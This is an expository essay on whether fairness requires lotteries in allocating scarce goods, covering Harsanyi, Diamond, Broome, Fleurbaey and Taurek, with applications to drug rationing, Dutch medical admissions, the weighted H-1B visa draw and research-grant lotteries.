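The other step is to find those separate values. A utility of 0.6 for an apple means Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society must be indifferent as well, so $W(0.6,0) = 0.6\,W(1,0)$. By the same argument, $W(0,0.3) = 0.3\,W(0,1)$. The two values add up to $0.6\,W(1,0) + 0.3\,W(0,1)$, so the weights are $W(1,0)$ and $W(0,1)$.

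Egalitarians may object to the first step. Ann and Bob do well or badly together under the first use of the coin, but under the second, one of them always does better. Somebody who dislikes inequality could reasonably prefer the first, but the assumptions rule out that preference.

The theorem doesn't require equal weights. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities may not measure how well off anybody is, since Ann's 0.6 only describes which gambles she would accept. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, think Sen's logical point is correct but that further assumptions could connect the utilities to how well off people are. They also explain that the theorem needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no social ranking can satisfy the equivalent assumptions, except in some special cases.

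### The assumption that Diamond rejects

Diamond objected to the second assumption, that society's ranking fits expected utility theory, and in particular to the theory's independence axiom. If society is indifferent between two options, this axiom requires it to stay indifferent when we mix each with the same chance of a third option.

Society is indifferent between giving the good to person 1 and giving it to person 2. Mixing each option with a 50% chance of giving the good to person 1 makes the first option a certain gift to person 1 and the second a coin toss between the two people. By independence, society must be indifferent between the certain gift and the coin toss.

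The sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, leads to the same result when applied to Diamond's table column by column. If the coin lands heads, the policies have the same outcome. If it lands tails, different people get the good, but society is indifferent between those outcomes. The coin toss is therefore no better in either column, so the principle implies that it is no better overall, but Diamond thinks it is better.

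Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the name State Dominance for the principle that if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however the world turns out, the option is at least as good overall. This principle is a lot to give up, because even rank-dependent theories would keep it if society used them to rank policies. Bradley and Stefánsson describe these theories as arguably the most commonly defended rivals to expected utility as a standard of rational choice, so it isn't enough for Diamond's supporters to point out that expected utility theory has other critics.

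Multiplying the two people's expected utilities instead of adding them gives a simple welfare function that ranks the options as Diamond does. A certain gift to either person scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and the coin toss scores $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If person 1's chance is $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half. This function violates independence, which does not allow a mixture of two equally ranked gifts to rank above both of them.

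However, the plain product breaks the Pareto condition, because throwing the good away scores 0, the same as giving it to person 1. We can fix this by assigning 1 to going without the good and 2 to getting it. Throwing the good away then scores 1, giving it to one person for certain scores 2, and tossing a coin scores $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$.

### Epstein and Segal's alternative

Epstein and Segal worked out which welfare functions somebody with Diamond's view could use. They keep expected utility theory for individuals and the Pareto condition for society, along with a technical condition of continuity. They then replace independence with two assumptions:

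- Mixture symmetry. If society is indifferent between two options, it is indifferent between a lottery that picks the first with probability 1/3 and one that picks it with probability 2/3. The same holds for any other pair of mirror-image probabilities.
- Randomisation preference. If society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer the first and others the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

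They prove that a social ranking satisfies all these conditions if and only if some quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents it. The function must increase with each person's utility. If two different combinations of utilities are equally good, it must also give a 50–50 mixture of them a higher value than either one.

The easier half of the proof shows that quadratic functions satisfy mixture symmetry. As we move probability from one option to the other, a quadratic function traces a parabola. If the two options are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends, so it is symmetrical about the middle. If it also bends downwards, its peak is at 50:50. The harder half shows that no other kind of function meets the conditions.

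Epstein and Segal give a family of examples in which everybody counts equally,

$$W = \lambda\sum_i u_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} u_iu_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

With two people and $\lambda = 0$, this is twice the product. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, it approaches the square of the sum, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. If we again count going without as 1 and getting the good as 2, the coin toss scores $0.5(1-\lambda)$ more than the certain gift. So a planner can choose $\lambda$ to reflect how much fair chances matter compared with the total.

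The theorem concerns ties, but the same functions apply when one person would benefit more. Suppose each person starts with a utility of 1, and getting the good adds 1 for the first person and $b$ for the second. If the first person gets the good with probability $p$ and the second gets it otherwise, the product of their expected utilities is $(1+p)(1+b(1-p))$. The planner maximises this product by setting $p$ to $1/(2b)$, capped at 1.

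| Second person's benefit | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.75 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.60 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.50 or less | 100% | 0 |

The patient at 0.99 now has almost an even chance. But a patient who would benefit half as much as the other still has none, so even a welfare function designed to favour lotteries can exclude people.

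If we had given going without a utility of 0, the planner would have tossed a fair coin however small the second person's benefit was. The results therefore depend heavily on where each person's utility scale starts, and we can't work out that starting point from people's preferences between gambles. Mongin and Pivato point out that Sen's doubts about measuring utility apply to Epstein and Segal's result as much as to Harsanyi's.

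### Hasn't nature already held a lottery?

Harsanyi replied to his critics in 1975 that a planner should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) defended the axioms behind expected utility as "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those axioms are the right criteria. Sen seems to be right. When I choose between two gambles for myself, I have no one to treat unfairly, so an axiom could suit my choices but not the government's.

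Harsanyi's other argument is that even if randomness is valuable, we already have plenty of it. Who became person 1 and who became person 2 was an accident of birth. He asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

Epstein and Segal discuss a version of this problem in which the army must draft one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. Always drafting the green-eyed person might look as random as tossing a coin, because before they were born, either of them could have ended up with green eyes.

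But this argument would excuse almost any fixed rule. Before birth, either of them could also have belonged to a despised religion, so by the same reasoning, drafting members of that religion would be a fair lottery too. Few people would accept this from a draft board. Appealing to chances before birth is an extreme form of the case of the two fifty-year-olds, where an official settled their dispute using lottery numbers the two had drawn as university applicants.

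Epstein and Segal's own answer is more cautious. Their assumption of randomisation preference calls for a lottery only when society is indifferent between the options, and a natural lottery can end that indifference. For example, a random allocation of genes would have seemed fair before anyone had any, but hardly anyone wants the government to reshuffle them now. Once people have their genes, they no longer have equal claims to the best ones.

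Harsanyi's planner handles this kind of case worse than Diamond's. As Sen noted, a utilitarian would be indifferent about reshuffling the genes. Epstein and Segal add a more alarming example, in which organ transplants are free and perfectly safe. When somebody's kidneys fail, the government could pick a healthy person by lot and force the two to swap. The total is the same whoever has the working kidneys, so a utilitarian who looks only at the total should be indifferent to the swap. Epstein and Segal's planner can reject it, because chance has already determined whose kidneys failed.

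But the model doesn't determine which natural lotteries count. Whether randomisation preference calls for a coin toss in the draft depends on whether society is still indifferent between drafting the two people, and the model takes this as given. Someone can consistently want a lottery for the draft and none for genes, but the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model.

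Harsanyi argues that we should think about a distribution among people as if it were a gamble over which of them we will be. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), a questionnaire experiment, tested whether people do this by comparing how respondents ranked distributions of money payoffs in a risky situation with how they ranked distributions of income among persons. The rankings differed in important and systematic ways, whatever the respondents' cultural background. This is evidence against Harsanyi's approach as a description of how people think, but he could reply that they ought to think differently. The experiment compared distributions, not ways of choosing a winner, so it didn't measure how many people share Diamond's preference for the coin.

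### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

John Broome suggested a way to keep both the coin toss and the axiom. If person 2 goes without and never had a chance, something bad has happened to them beyond going without, and we should include it when we describe the outcome.

Suppose this unfairness is as bad for person 2 as losing 0.2 of the good. Giving the good to person 1 for certain then has a total utility of 0.8 whichever way the coin lands, while the coin toss has a total of 1. The toss is better in both columns of Diamond's table, so preferring it no longer violates State Dominance, and a planner who adds up utilities will choose it.

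This is quite a convincing account of what bothers people, since "I never had a chance" sounds like a complaint about something that happened to the speaker. But redescribing outcomes in this way could defend any preference. A planner who thought it best to hold a draw that favours the taller person by 70 to 30 could say that losing that draw is a better outcome than losing a fair one. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, remarks that once outcomes include the history behind them, the independence axiom "loses its bite".

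One could insist on counting only differences that give somebody a good reason to care. Unfair treatment would count and the taller person's 70% would not. That seems sensible, but we would then be relying entirely on our views about fairness, and the axiom would no longer give us an independent reason to prefer one policy to another.

Expected utility theory also raises a more technical difficulty, because it requires society to rank every possible lottery over outcomes. If "person 1 wins a fair toss against person 2" is an outcome, one of those lotteries must produce it for certain. But if person 1 is certain to win a toss, the toss isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Broome that outcomes need careful description, but they question whether outcomes can be redescribed his way without contradiction.

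Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat the chance itself as a good. Half a chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 and half a chance is worth 0.6, a coin toss between two patients has a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to one of them without a toss. A planner who adds up the value of each patient's prospects could therefore favour the toss. On its own, this view would make fairness depend on patients' attitudes to risk. If both patients valued half a chance at only 0.4, the toss would total 0.8 and the planner would have a reason not to hold it. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore allow for a planner who also cares directly about the equality of chances, whatever the patients think of them.

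### Would the planner have to toss again?

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the planner is about to give the good to person 1. The planner could either give it to person 1 for certain or toss the coin again, which is the choice we started with. If tossing was better then, it seems to be better now, and the planner will go on tossing for ever.

Mark Machina replied to this kind of objection in 1989. In his example, a mother has a present to give to one of her two children, and she would rather draw lots than choose. The child who loses can't reasonably demand a second draw, having already had a fair chance in the first. More generally, what it makes sense to do after a draw can depend on the risks people ran in it.

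The arithmetic supports the mother. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that tossing again after the first child wins would not give the two children equal chances. The first child would have to win twice, which gives that child a 1/4 chance overall and the other 3/4. The product of their chances falls from 1/4 to 3/16. If the mother decided in advance to toss twice and ignore the first result whatever it was, the chances would stay equal, but she would gain nothing over tossing once.

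The objection relies on the assumption, which decision theorists call consequentialism, that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. (This is narrower than the moral theory of the same name.) Most of us reject this assumption when we keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

Epstein and Segal show how a planner could take the past into account. Two people need a treatment that only one can have, and it is worth 10 to whoever gets it. They also have two units of money to share. One unit is worth 2 to either person, and both units together are worth 3. A planner who maximises the product of expected utilities tosses a coin for the treatment and gives each person one unit of money. Each person then has an expected utility of 7, because the winner gets 12 and the loser gets 2.

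Person 1 wins and receives the treatment. If the planner now ignores the toss and maximises the product again, splitting the money gives $12 \times 2 = 24$, while giving it all to the loser gives $10 \times 3 = 30$, so the planner breaks the agreement. If the two people had known this would happen, each would have had an expected utility of only 6.5 before the toss, so the planner's change of plan makes both of them worse off from that standpoint.

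The remedy is to include in the calculation what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Under tails, person 1 would have had 2 and person 2 would have had 12, so the planner should maximise $(u_1+2)(u_2+12)$. Splitting the money scores $14 \times 14 = 196$ and giving it all to the loser scores $12 \times 15 = 180$, so the planner keeps to the plan. The loser now counts for less at the margin because the calculation includes the 12 they would have had under tails.

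Bradley and Stefánsson describe a harder case with three people. A planner can give Red a prize worth 1, or toss a coin between Blue and Green, which reduces the prize's value to, say, 0.99. Someone who wants to spread the chances may prefer the toss. But if Blue wins, the planner could still do slightly more good by giving the prize to Red, and could have foreseen this from the start. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that Blue and Green both benefited from having a chance, and that switching to Red would take this benefit away.

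Henning would not accept that answer, because he thinks a coin toss adds nothing of value. But the disagreement is then about whether chances are valuable rather than whether the planner is consistent. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about choices over time in general. If someone values a kind of prospect in its own right, their willingness to give something up for it later doesn't show that they are irrational.

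### Should a planner look only at who ends up with what?

Fleurbaey argues against Diamond's intuition more directly. In his example, a device has a name written on it, and the person named gets the good. If the name is Ann, using the device amounts to giving the good to Ann, and an impartial planner should think this neither better nor worse than if the name were Bob. Covering the name so that the planner can't read it shouldn't make the policy any better, since the planner didn't mind which name was there. A coin is much like the covered device, because the way somebody throws it determines how it will land. On this view, tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to Ann.

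Fleurbaey concludes that the planner should judge policies as an omniscient observer would. Such an observer would see one winner and one loser under either policy. Ann and Bob may each believe they have a 50% chance, but one of them has false hopes and the other has needless fears.

Fleurbaey admits that the certain gift would be worse if Ann got the good because, for example, she was the niece of the king's butler. To avoid this, he supposes that an earlier coin toss picked her. Diamond's supporters can agree that the two policies are then equally good, because Bob had a 50% chance under both. They object to a policy that gives Bob no chance at any stage, and the revised example no longer includes one. Fleurbaey's argument is also weaker if the draw is truly random, because even an omniscient observer couldn't know the winner beforehand. He replies that we would still know that one person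 will win and one will lose, but Diamond's point was that this isn't all that matters.

Fleurbaey's approach looks stronger if we add a third policy, under which Ann and Bob either both get the good or both go without.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the good | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
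| Toss a coin for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both get it or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between the three policies. Fleurbaey thinks that, intuitively, each policy is better than the one above it. A planner who looks only at people's chances can't distinguish the second policy from the third, and one who looks only at final outcomes can't distinguish the first from the second. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1997 that a planner should combine both kinds of measure. The last column combines them in a simple way and ranks the policies in the same order as Fleurbaey.

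Fleurbaey prefers to base the evaluation on final outcomes alone. For each possible outcome, his planner finds the utility level that, if everybody had it, would be just as good as that outcome, then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) illustrate the idea with an example in which Ann and Bob could either toss a coin for the good or compromise, with each getting something they value exactly as much as a 50% chance of it.

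If the planner measures inequality with square roots, an outcome of 1 for one person and 0 for the other is only as good as 0.25 for each. The coin toss therefore scores 0.25 and the compromise scores 0.5. The product of expected utilities is 0.25 for both options, so a planner who maximises it would be indifferent between them. That seems a defect, because the coin toss always leaves one person with nothing and the compromise does not.

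But Fleurbaey's planner can overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.4 to each person. Ann and Bob would both rather toss the coin, because an even chance of winning is worth 0.5. The planner still chooses the compromise, because it values the compromise at 0.4 and the toss at 0.25. Fleurbaey accepts this, since an omniscient observer would know that one of them is about to regret the toss. His approach fits Harsanyi's advice that egalitarians should reject the Pareto condition rather than expected utility theory. Epstein and Segal instead keep the Pareto condition and reject expected utility theory.

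Suppose ten trapped miners each face a 50% risk of death. The government could spend the same money on a rescue or on making roads slightly safer, and either would prevent two deaths on average. A planner who counts only final outcomes has no reason to prefer the rescue, but one who cares about unequal chances does, because the miners face by far the greatest risk. Fleurbaey thinks this concern explains much of people's willingness to spend more on rescuing identified victims than on preventing future deaths.

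Under Fleurbaey's approach, person 2 has no complaint about having had no chance if there is only one good and the planner was impartial. Anyone who still feels that person 2 was wronged has to either reject State Dominance or count the wrong as part of the outcome.

### A planner whose choices are random

The theories so far begin with how society should rank its options. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) instead models how often society should choose each option. A person's choices can also vary in this model, so someone might choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. The paper's version of the Pareto condition applies to these probabilities. If everybody would choose A more often than B, the planner must do so too, and the same goes for certain other statements about choice probabilities on which everybody agrees.

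A planner provably satisfies this condition exactly when its choices come from a weighted average of people's random utilities. If each person always makes the same choice, the planner in effect picks one person at random, using the weights as probabilities, and does what that person wants.

In Diamond's example, persons 1 and 2 each want the good for themselves. With equal weights, the new planner gives each of them a 50% chance. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their chances are 60% and 40%, whereas Harsanyi's planner would always give the good to person 1. The new planner chooses a coin toss when the weights are equal without assuming that lotteries are fair, and everyone with a positive weight has some chance.

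This approach also avoids comparing how strongly different people want things, which Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey regard as an advantage. They mainly want to evaluate price changes, where it lets them justify looking at the effect on the median consumer as well as the average one. It looks less attractive for allocating a scarce treatment, because equal weights give two patients a 50% chance each even if one will die without it and the other will have a sore knee.

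A planner of this kind can also miss a good compromise. Suppose Ann and Bob could each have something worth 0.9 instead of competing for a good worth 1. Each would always choose the whole good over the compromise, so the planner never chooses the compromise. Yet both would prefer the compromise to the planner's coin toss, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them.

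## Should people with weaker claims still get a chance?

In Diamond's example both people have the same claim to the good, but real claims are seldom exactly equal. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that the case for a lottery extends to claims that are nearly equal. In a passage that Jain and colleagues quote, Broome thought it implausible that fairness should require equal chances for equal claims but leave people with "no chance at all when their claims fall only a little below equality".

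Broome's remedy is a weighted lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If one patient's claim to a kidney has a strength of 1.0 and another's has a strength of 0.9, their chances are 52.6% and 47.4%. The claim the kidney satisfies then has an average strength of 0.953, about 5% less than if the first patient always received it.

Broome's proposal rests on the view that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Broome thinks the patient who would benefit less still has a claim, because the kidney was owed to them too, whereas a utilitarian only compares the two patients' benefits. A hospital can't divide a kidney as it could divide money, so it gives each patient a chance of getting it as a "surrogate satisfaction". Broome doesn't think fairness is all that matters, and accepts that a large enough benefit could justify some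 unfairness.

### How far does the argument reach?

Broome's argument is against a sudden drop from an equal chance to none, and many rules avoid such a drop. A hospital could use the squares of the claims, which would give the two patients chances of 55.2% and 44.8%. It could also lower the weaker patient's chance in a straight line, from 50% for a claim of 1.0 to zero for a claim of 0.5. The second patient would then have a 40% chance, and anyone with a claim below 0.5 would have none. So one can accept Broome's argument for a patient with a claim of 0.9 and still think that a patient with a claim of 0.1 should have no chance. To justify exactly proportional chances, one also has to accept that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

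With two people, a proportional lottery costs less than one might expect. If the weaker claim has strength $c$ and the stronger has strength 1, the expected loss is the weaker person's chance multiplied by the gap between the claims:

$$\frac{c}{1+c}\,(1-c).$$

| Weaker claim | Weaker person's chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 47.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
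| 0.10 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With two people, the loss is never more than about 17%, because someone with a very weak claim seldom wins. But many weak claims together can leave the person with the strongest claim little chance of winning. If one person has a claim of 1.0 and 100 others each have a claim of 0.1, the person with the strong claim has only a 9% chance, and the expected strength of the satisfied claim falls to 0.18.

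The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome with a case in which one person will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger without it. Hooker said that "a great unfairness would occur" if the second person won a weighted lottery. That seems right to me as a judgment of the outcome. It is hard to defend the lottery by saying that this outcome was unlikely, because if 100 people might each lose a finger, one of them would probably win.

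The objection has less force when the claims are 1.0 and 0.9. The patient with the stronger claim can complain of losing to somebody with a slightly weaker one, but without a lottery, the other patient could complain that this slight difference left them with no chance. In 1,000 such lotteries, about 474 kidneys would go to the patient with the weaker claim. Whether that is too many depends on how much the 0.1 difference matters in each case, since a few months of life matter less than the difference between saving a life and saving a finger.

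A critic could instead reject Broome's starting point and argue that we toss a coin between equal claims only because we have no reason to prefer either. Even a small difference would then supply a reason, and the coin would be unnecessary. However, this doesn't explain why a coin is fairer than alphabetical order, which would also break the tie. The critic might answer that a coin prevents favouritism. But an official can most easily favour a friend when two scores are close, so that answer also supports a lottery for near ties.

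### Saving one person or five

A related dispute concerns equal claims in groups of different sizes. In 1977 John Taurek described a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance of survival. Others favour a weighted lottery in which each of the six people has one ticket and the winner's whole group gets the drug.

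| Rule | Single person's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| One ticket each | 16.7% | 83.3% | 4.33 |

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon discuss an argument for saving the larger group. If the choice between saving one person and saving another is a tie, adding a second person to one side should make a difference, or we would be treating that person as though they weren't there. Scanlon concludes that the extra person breaks the tie, and sees no reason to then hold a weighted lottery.

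But a weighted lottery also lets the extra person make a difference. With one person against two, it gives the pair a two-thirds chance, instead of the one-half they would get from Taurek's coin toss. The requirement to count everybody therefore rules out the coin toss more clearly than it rules out the lottery.

Jens Timmermann reached the same odds in 2004 without adding anyone's claims together. In his procedure, the rescuer spins a wheel with an equal section for each person. If it stops at one of the five, the rescuer must save that person, and can then save the other four without making the single person any worse off. Ben Saunders defended weighted lotteries on similar grounds in 2009, partly in reply to Scanlon and to Iwao Hirose.

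Hirose gave a short argument in 2001 that also avoids adding claims together. Saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob, since it shouldn't matter whose life it is. Saving both Bob and Carl is better than saving only Bob, so it is also better than saving Ann. This is a strong argument about which outcome is better, but a supporter of Diamond can accept it and still say that Ann should have had a chance. The two sides disagree about whether chances matter apart from outcomes, as they did when the total was the same.

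Timmermann's wheel would help patient 1 in the four-patient kidney exchange, where either patients 1 and 2 can swap donors or patients 2, 3 and 4 can swap in a ring. The programme arranges the two-way swap if the wheel stops at patient 1, and can arrange the ring if it stops at anyone else. Patient 1's chance of a transplant rises from zero to 25%, and the expected number of transplants falls from 3 to 2.75.

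In another of Kamm's examples, we can either save Ann's life, or save Bob's life and also cure Carl's sore throat. Kamm thinks Ann should still get an equal chance of survival, because the sore throat is trivial compared with what she stands to lose. The same reasoning would support a coin toss between patients whose weights differ only slightly, such as 1.00 and 0.99.

If we always treat small differences as ties, however, we have to set a cutoff for "small". Suppose we ignore gaps of up to 0.05. A patient with a claim of 0.95 then gets an even chance against a patient at 1.00, while a patient at 0.94 gets none. Broome's objection to sudden drops applies to the patient at 0.94. A proportional lottery avoids this problem, but it gives the sore throat a little influence.

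### What a chance is worth, and how to measure a claim

One could object that a weighted lottery doesn't even partly satisfy a loser's claim, since a patient who had a 47.4% chance of a kidney and lost gets no part of one. Broome concedes some of this with the phrase "surrogate satisfaction". The chance is the next best thing to a share of the kidney, and a patient who loses still has an unmet claim.

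The objection that a chance is worthless to someone who loses also applies when claims are equal. If that's right, tossing a coin between two identical patients is no fairer than giving the kidney to the first one. Henning accepts that conclusion. People who think the coin toss is fairer already believe that a chance counts for something, so they can't use the objection only against lotteries between people with unequal claims.

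Measuring claims is a more practical difficulty. A hospital can rank patients by knowing only whose claim is stronger, but to run a proportional lottery it must know the ratio between their claims. Suppose a transplant would let one patient live for 10 more years, to the age of 60, and another for 9 more years, to 59. If the claim is the number of extra years, their chances in the lottery are 52.6% and 47.4%. If it is the age the patient would reach, they are 50.4% and 49.6%. Claims also rarely depend on a single number. Need, merit and time on a waiting list may all count, and they have no obvious common scale.

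Kirkpatrick and Eastwood rejected Broome's framework in 2015 because of difficulties like these, according to Jain and colleagues, who reply that every way of allocating resources, including utilitarian ones, faces the same problem. The reply is only partly right, because a ranking needs less information than a lottery. But a lottery is much less sensitive to mistakes. If a doctor rates the weaker claim at 0.92 instead of 0.90, that patient's chance rises by about half a percentage point. Under a ranking, an equally small mistake can decide who gets the kidney when the claims are close.

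### Two conditions for a selection rule

Jain and colleagues turn Broome's view into conditions that one can check. They consider rules that select people one at a time until all the places are full. In each round $t$, every remaining person $i$ has a claim $c_i$ and a probability $w_{i,t}$ of being the next person chosen. The rule must satisfy

$$c_i > c_j \Rightarrow w_{i,t} > w_{j,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i > 0 \Rightarrow w_{i,t} > 0.$$

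The first condition requires that people with stronger claims get a better chance, and the second requires that everyone with a claim gets some chance. Dividing each remaining claim by the sum of the remaining claims gives probabilities that satisfy both.

A top-$k$ rule, which always selects the $k$ people with the strongest claims, breaks the second condition because it gives everyone else no chance. It also breaks the first. If there is one place and the claims are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the people with claims of 0.9 and 0.1 both have no chance, although one claim is nine times as strong as the other. A draw that gives everyone an equal chance satisfies the second condition but breaks the first.

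These conditions are weaker than Broome's own proposal. A rule that gave probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% to people with claims of 1.00 and 0.99 would satisfy both, but Broome would probably not be content with it.

To answer Hooker, Jain and colleagues suggest a partial lottery. If there were 25 places for 100 people, half the places could go to the people with the strongest claims, and the rest could be allocated by a weighted lottery among the next 25 people. Everyone below about the 62nd percentile would have no chance. Those at the bottom of the lottery group would have a chance of very roughly one-half, so a tiny difference in claims could still reduce someone's chance from that to zero. The partial lottery makes the sudden drop smaller and moves it lower in the ranking, but doesn't remove it.

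The researchers simulated five kinds of population, including one with mostly average claims and others with many strong or many weak ones. They assumed that a person's claim was exactly their probability of being useful to the decision-maker, which makes the estimated loss from using lotteries as large as possible. Their partial lottery reduced expected utility by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever share of people the rule selected. The loss grew faster than the amount of randomness, and full lotteries reduced utility most when places were scarcest. When claims were mostly average and there were places for a quarter of the people and at least three decision-makers, a utility loss of about 2% brought a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

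### Lotteries based on uncertain predictions

Jain and colleagues' second argument is that when predictions are uncertain, a fixed rule unfairly makes the same people bear every mistake. They add that some of the utility a lottery seems to give up may not be real, since the predictions may not be good enough to tell whether it would have existed.

To test this, they used 2003 Swiss data to predict which of 78,294 people, none of whom had received help from unemployment programmes, would stay unemployed for at least a year. About 44% did, so selecting people at random would be right about 44% of the time. Selecting the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model, so more than a third of those selected did not stay unemployed that long.

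A lottery for half the places, held among people near the cut-off, lowered the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place. The others entered a lottery, each with a weight equal to the share of versions that had put them in the top quarter. With one type of model, a random forest, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. Allocating the same share of places by lottery among people near the cut-off gave a success rate of 63.7%.

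Lotteries can thus sacrifice little when predictions are poor, but they still exclude most people. From the figures for the random forest, I calculate that about 17% of people were certain of a place, 15% were in the lottery and 68% had no chance because none of the 11 versions put them in the top quarter. All the versions used the same recorded facts, so they might all be wrong about the same person.

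The researchers also tried a lottery for people whose records were unlike most others in the data. It affected only about 2% of the places and reduced utility slightly more than randomising the same number near the cut-off. They don't want any of these methods used in criminal trials, where a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how they compare with other defendants.

### Medicines and medical schools

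Hospitals have used weighted lotteries when a drug was scarce. In 2020 the University of Pittsburgh developed one for COVID-19 treatments such as remdesivir. It raised the chances of essential workers and people from deprived areas by a quarter, and halved the chances of patients who would probably die of another illness within a year. If the ordinary chance was 40%, essential workers and people from deprived areas would have a 50% chance, and the patients with another fatal illness would have a 20% chance. A strict ranking might have given those patients no chance at all.

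Dutch medical schools used a weighted lottery for decades, giving better odds to applicants with better school grades. In the 1990s an applicant with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost the draw, which caused a public outcry. The government then gave automatic places to applicants with an average of at least 8. This dealt with Hooker's objection for the best applicants, but someone with an average of 7.9 still had to enter the lottery, while someone with 8.0 did not. The Netherlands later replaced these lotteries with selection by the universities, then allowed lotteries again from 2023.

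### Work visas in the United States

The US government has considered both a ranking and a weighted lottery for allocating H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The annual limit is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Demand has exceeded the limit for more than a decade, and until recently the government chose among applicants by an unweighted lottery. A person could improve their odds by having several employers register them, until the government changed the lottery in 2024 so that each person counted once.

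In January 2021 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would have ranked registrations by wage level. The levels run from I to IV and compare a job's pay with that of similar jobs nearby, so a level I software engineer may earn more than a level IV worker in another field. The department expected the ranking would probably leave level I with no visas. A federal court struck down the rule that September because the government had issued it improperly. The court did not decide whether ranking by wage was lawful, and the department withdrew the rule.

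The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced the unweighted draw with a weighted one from 27 February 2026. People at wage levels I, II, III and IV get one, two, three and four entries respectively. The department now says that the 2021 ranking would have left lower-paid workers with "little or no opportunity". Some commenters who supported the new rule complained that they had lost several unweighted draws despite level IV wages. Such complaints are to be expected when a lottery ignores how strong people's claims are.

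The department's reasons have little to do with Broome's argument, though. It wants to encourage higher wages and bring in more highly skilled workers, while letting employers hire at every level. It's also unclear whether a high wage gives a worker a claim to a visa, in the sense of being owed one. The rule shows that a government can run a weighted lottery on a large scale, but not whether the weights are fair.

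Four entries also don't quite give four times the chance. Suppose officials put all the entries in random order, then select people from the top of the list and skip anyone they have already selected. If they go through a fraction $f$ of the list, a person with $m$ entries has a chance of about

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

The department projected chances of 15.3%, 30.6%, 45.9% and 61.2% for the four levels, which are almost exactly in the ratio 1:2:3:4. But if level I's chance is 15.3%, the formula gives level IV only 48.5%. For the same number of registrations, officials would need to go further down the list to fill all the places, so level I's chance should be higher than projected and level IV's should be lower.

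The first results are incomplete. In *Analyzing Our H1B Selection Results FY2027*, the law firm Manifest Law reports success rates of 24.5%, 50.0%, 69.2% and 65.2% for its own clients at levels I to IV. If we set level I at 24.5%, the formula gives 43.0%, 57.0% and 67.5% for levels II to IV. The firm's clients may not be typical, and it would be odd for level III to have a better chance than level IV, so these figures are only a rough guide.

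Registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, which probably improved everyone's odds. According to Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*, a summary by another law firm, 17.7% of the selected registrations were at level I. This doesn't show how likely a level I registration was to be selected, but the share is well above what the department expected from a ranking. Ogletree, also a law firm, says that the government filled the limit without a second draw and had not released the selection rate.

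Small businesses and their lawyers called the weighted draw unlawful, but nobody had sued over it by March 2026, according to Biz Legal Services' *No Lawsuits Filed Against Weighted H-1B Lottery* (2026). The article repeats a *Forbes* report that the main reason was fear of government retaliation. The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that employers accept the rule or that it would survive in court.

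### Research grants

Funders of scientific research have used lotteries since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council began one. The Volkswagen Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and others have since done the same. Most of these funders first reject proposals that reviewers consider too weak. Some then choose at random from the rest, while others fund the best proposals and draw only from a middle group.

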